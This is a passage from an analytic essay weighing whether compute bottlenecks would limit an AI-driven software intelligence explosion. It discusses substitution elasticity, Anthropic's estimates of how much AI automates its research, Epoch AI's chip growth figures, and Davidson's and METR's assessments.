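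They also point out that speeding up progress 1.7 times is much harder than making employees 1.7 times as productive. In the formula with equal weights and fixed experiment compute, a 1.7-fold rise in research output requires 2.9 times as much thinking if σ is 1, and almost six times as much if σ is 0.5. If σ were zero, no amount of thinking would be enough. The estimate of 1.7 is therefore some evidence against Whitfill and Wu's lower result, unless Anthropic's experiment compute also began to grow faster.

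In September 2026, Anthropic published measurements of how much AI contributes to its model research and development. Tadepalli explains that the company sorted this work into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by the staff time they took, and rated how far AI had automated each one. By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings, and the company published only the totals.

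A share of the work is not a speedup. If Claude did its 26% instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go

1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

times as fast. The true effect could be larger, since Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, since people have to supervise it and experiments still take time.

None of these figures comes from a laboratory with a fixed supply of chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 Epoch AI estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3 times a year. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that growth in the computing power of chips sold each quarter had slowed to 2.5 times a year, from about sixfold in 2023. In November, it estimated that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026. If agent capacity keeps growing faster than the supply of chips, laboratories will have more and more thinking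 for each experiment they can run, and the value of σ will matter more.

### Is compute a hard limit?

The argument that compute will stop an intelligence explosion often starts with evidence from other industries. A post from Epoch AI cited an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. With equal weights on the two inputs, the same elasticity would cap AI research at about six times its present speed, however many brilliant AI researchers a laboratory had.

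Tom Davidson disputes this in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he describes as a rough research note. He argues that the manufacturing estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, so applying them to a thousandfold increase in thinking is a huge extrapolation. They also measure the effect of more workers, not better ones. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best, and the median answer was six times.

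He also argues that research needs experiments, and that compute matters only as a way of running them. AI researchers could design more informative experiments, stop hopeless ones early and learn more from small models. An algorithm that halves the compute needed for a given result also lets a laboratory run twice as many experiments at that level on the same chips. TasteVal gives this argument some support, since the best agent there needed less than half as much experiment compute as the human experts.

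Davidson also thinks a ceiling below ten times today's speed is implausible, given how much a laboratory could still optimize. He thinks σ is most likely between about 0.83 and 1. Across that range, ten times the thinking multiplies research output by 2.8 to 3.2, so the limit would hardly matter at first. A thousand times the thinking multiplies output by 10 to 32.

The strongest argument against a speedup is that progress may depend on large experiments. Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the efficiency gains they could account for came from two changes whose advantage grew with compute. If future gains are similar, a laboratory needs large runs to recognize them and large target runs to benefit from them. Better algorithms reduce this need less than Davidson suggests, because laboratories have used them to train more capable models rather than to keep frontier experiments small.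 Faster thinking also doesn't shorten a large run, which takes months.

Davidson replies that this argument would also rule out progress that has already happened. Over the past decade, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments that anyone could run fell sharply, yet algorithms kept improving. This is a good argument against the claim that progress depends only on the number of frontier-size experiments. It is weaker against the claim that progress depends on growing compute, because training runs grew throughout, and some of the measured improvement may have come from using the same algorithms at larger scale. With fixed compute, that source of improvement would disappear.

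Davidson lists his arguments roughly from least to most important, and the last is that progress needs just one route to better AI that avoids the limit. A laboratory might improve the software around its models, or train on data that the models produce, even if new architectures needed huge experiments. But a route that covers only part of the problem could produce a spurt of growth and then stall, just as a kernel has little room to improve once it runs close to the chip's top speed.

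METR's assessment favours Davidson's side for now. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration (RSI is recursive self-improvement). But a limit that begins to matter only after a hundredfold increase in thinking would be hard to see in a company that has sped up about twofold while adding chips.

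Despite the arguments he lists, Davidson gives only a 10–40% chance that software improvements will raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware. Smaller explosions are easier to reach. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden think such an explosion would probably (about 60%) fit more than three years of AI progress at the recent pace into less than a year. They give about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten years of progress.

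AI companies could test the disagreement directly. Ho and Whitfill suggest randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers. If teams with half the usual compute made nearly as much progress as the others, researchers would be replacing experiments with thinking fairly well. Cunningham and colleagues ask for figures that the companies could already collect. These include how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research, and what share of their technical advances AI produces.
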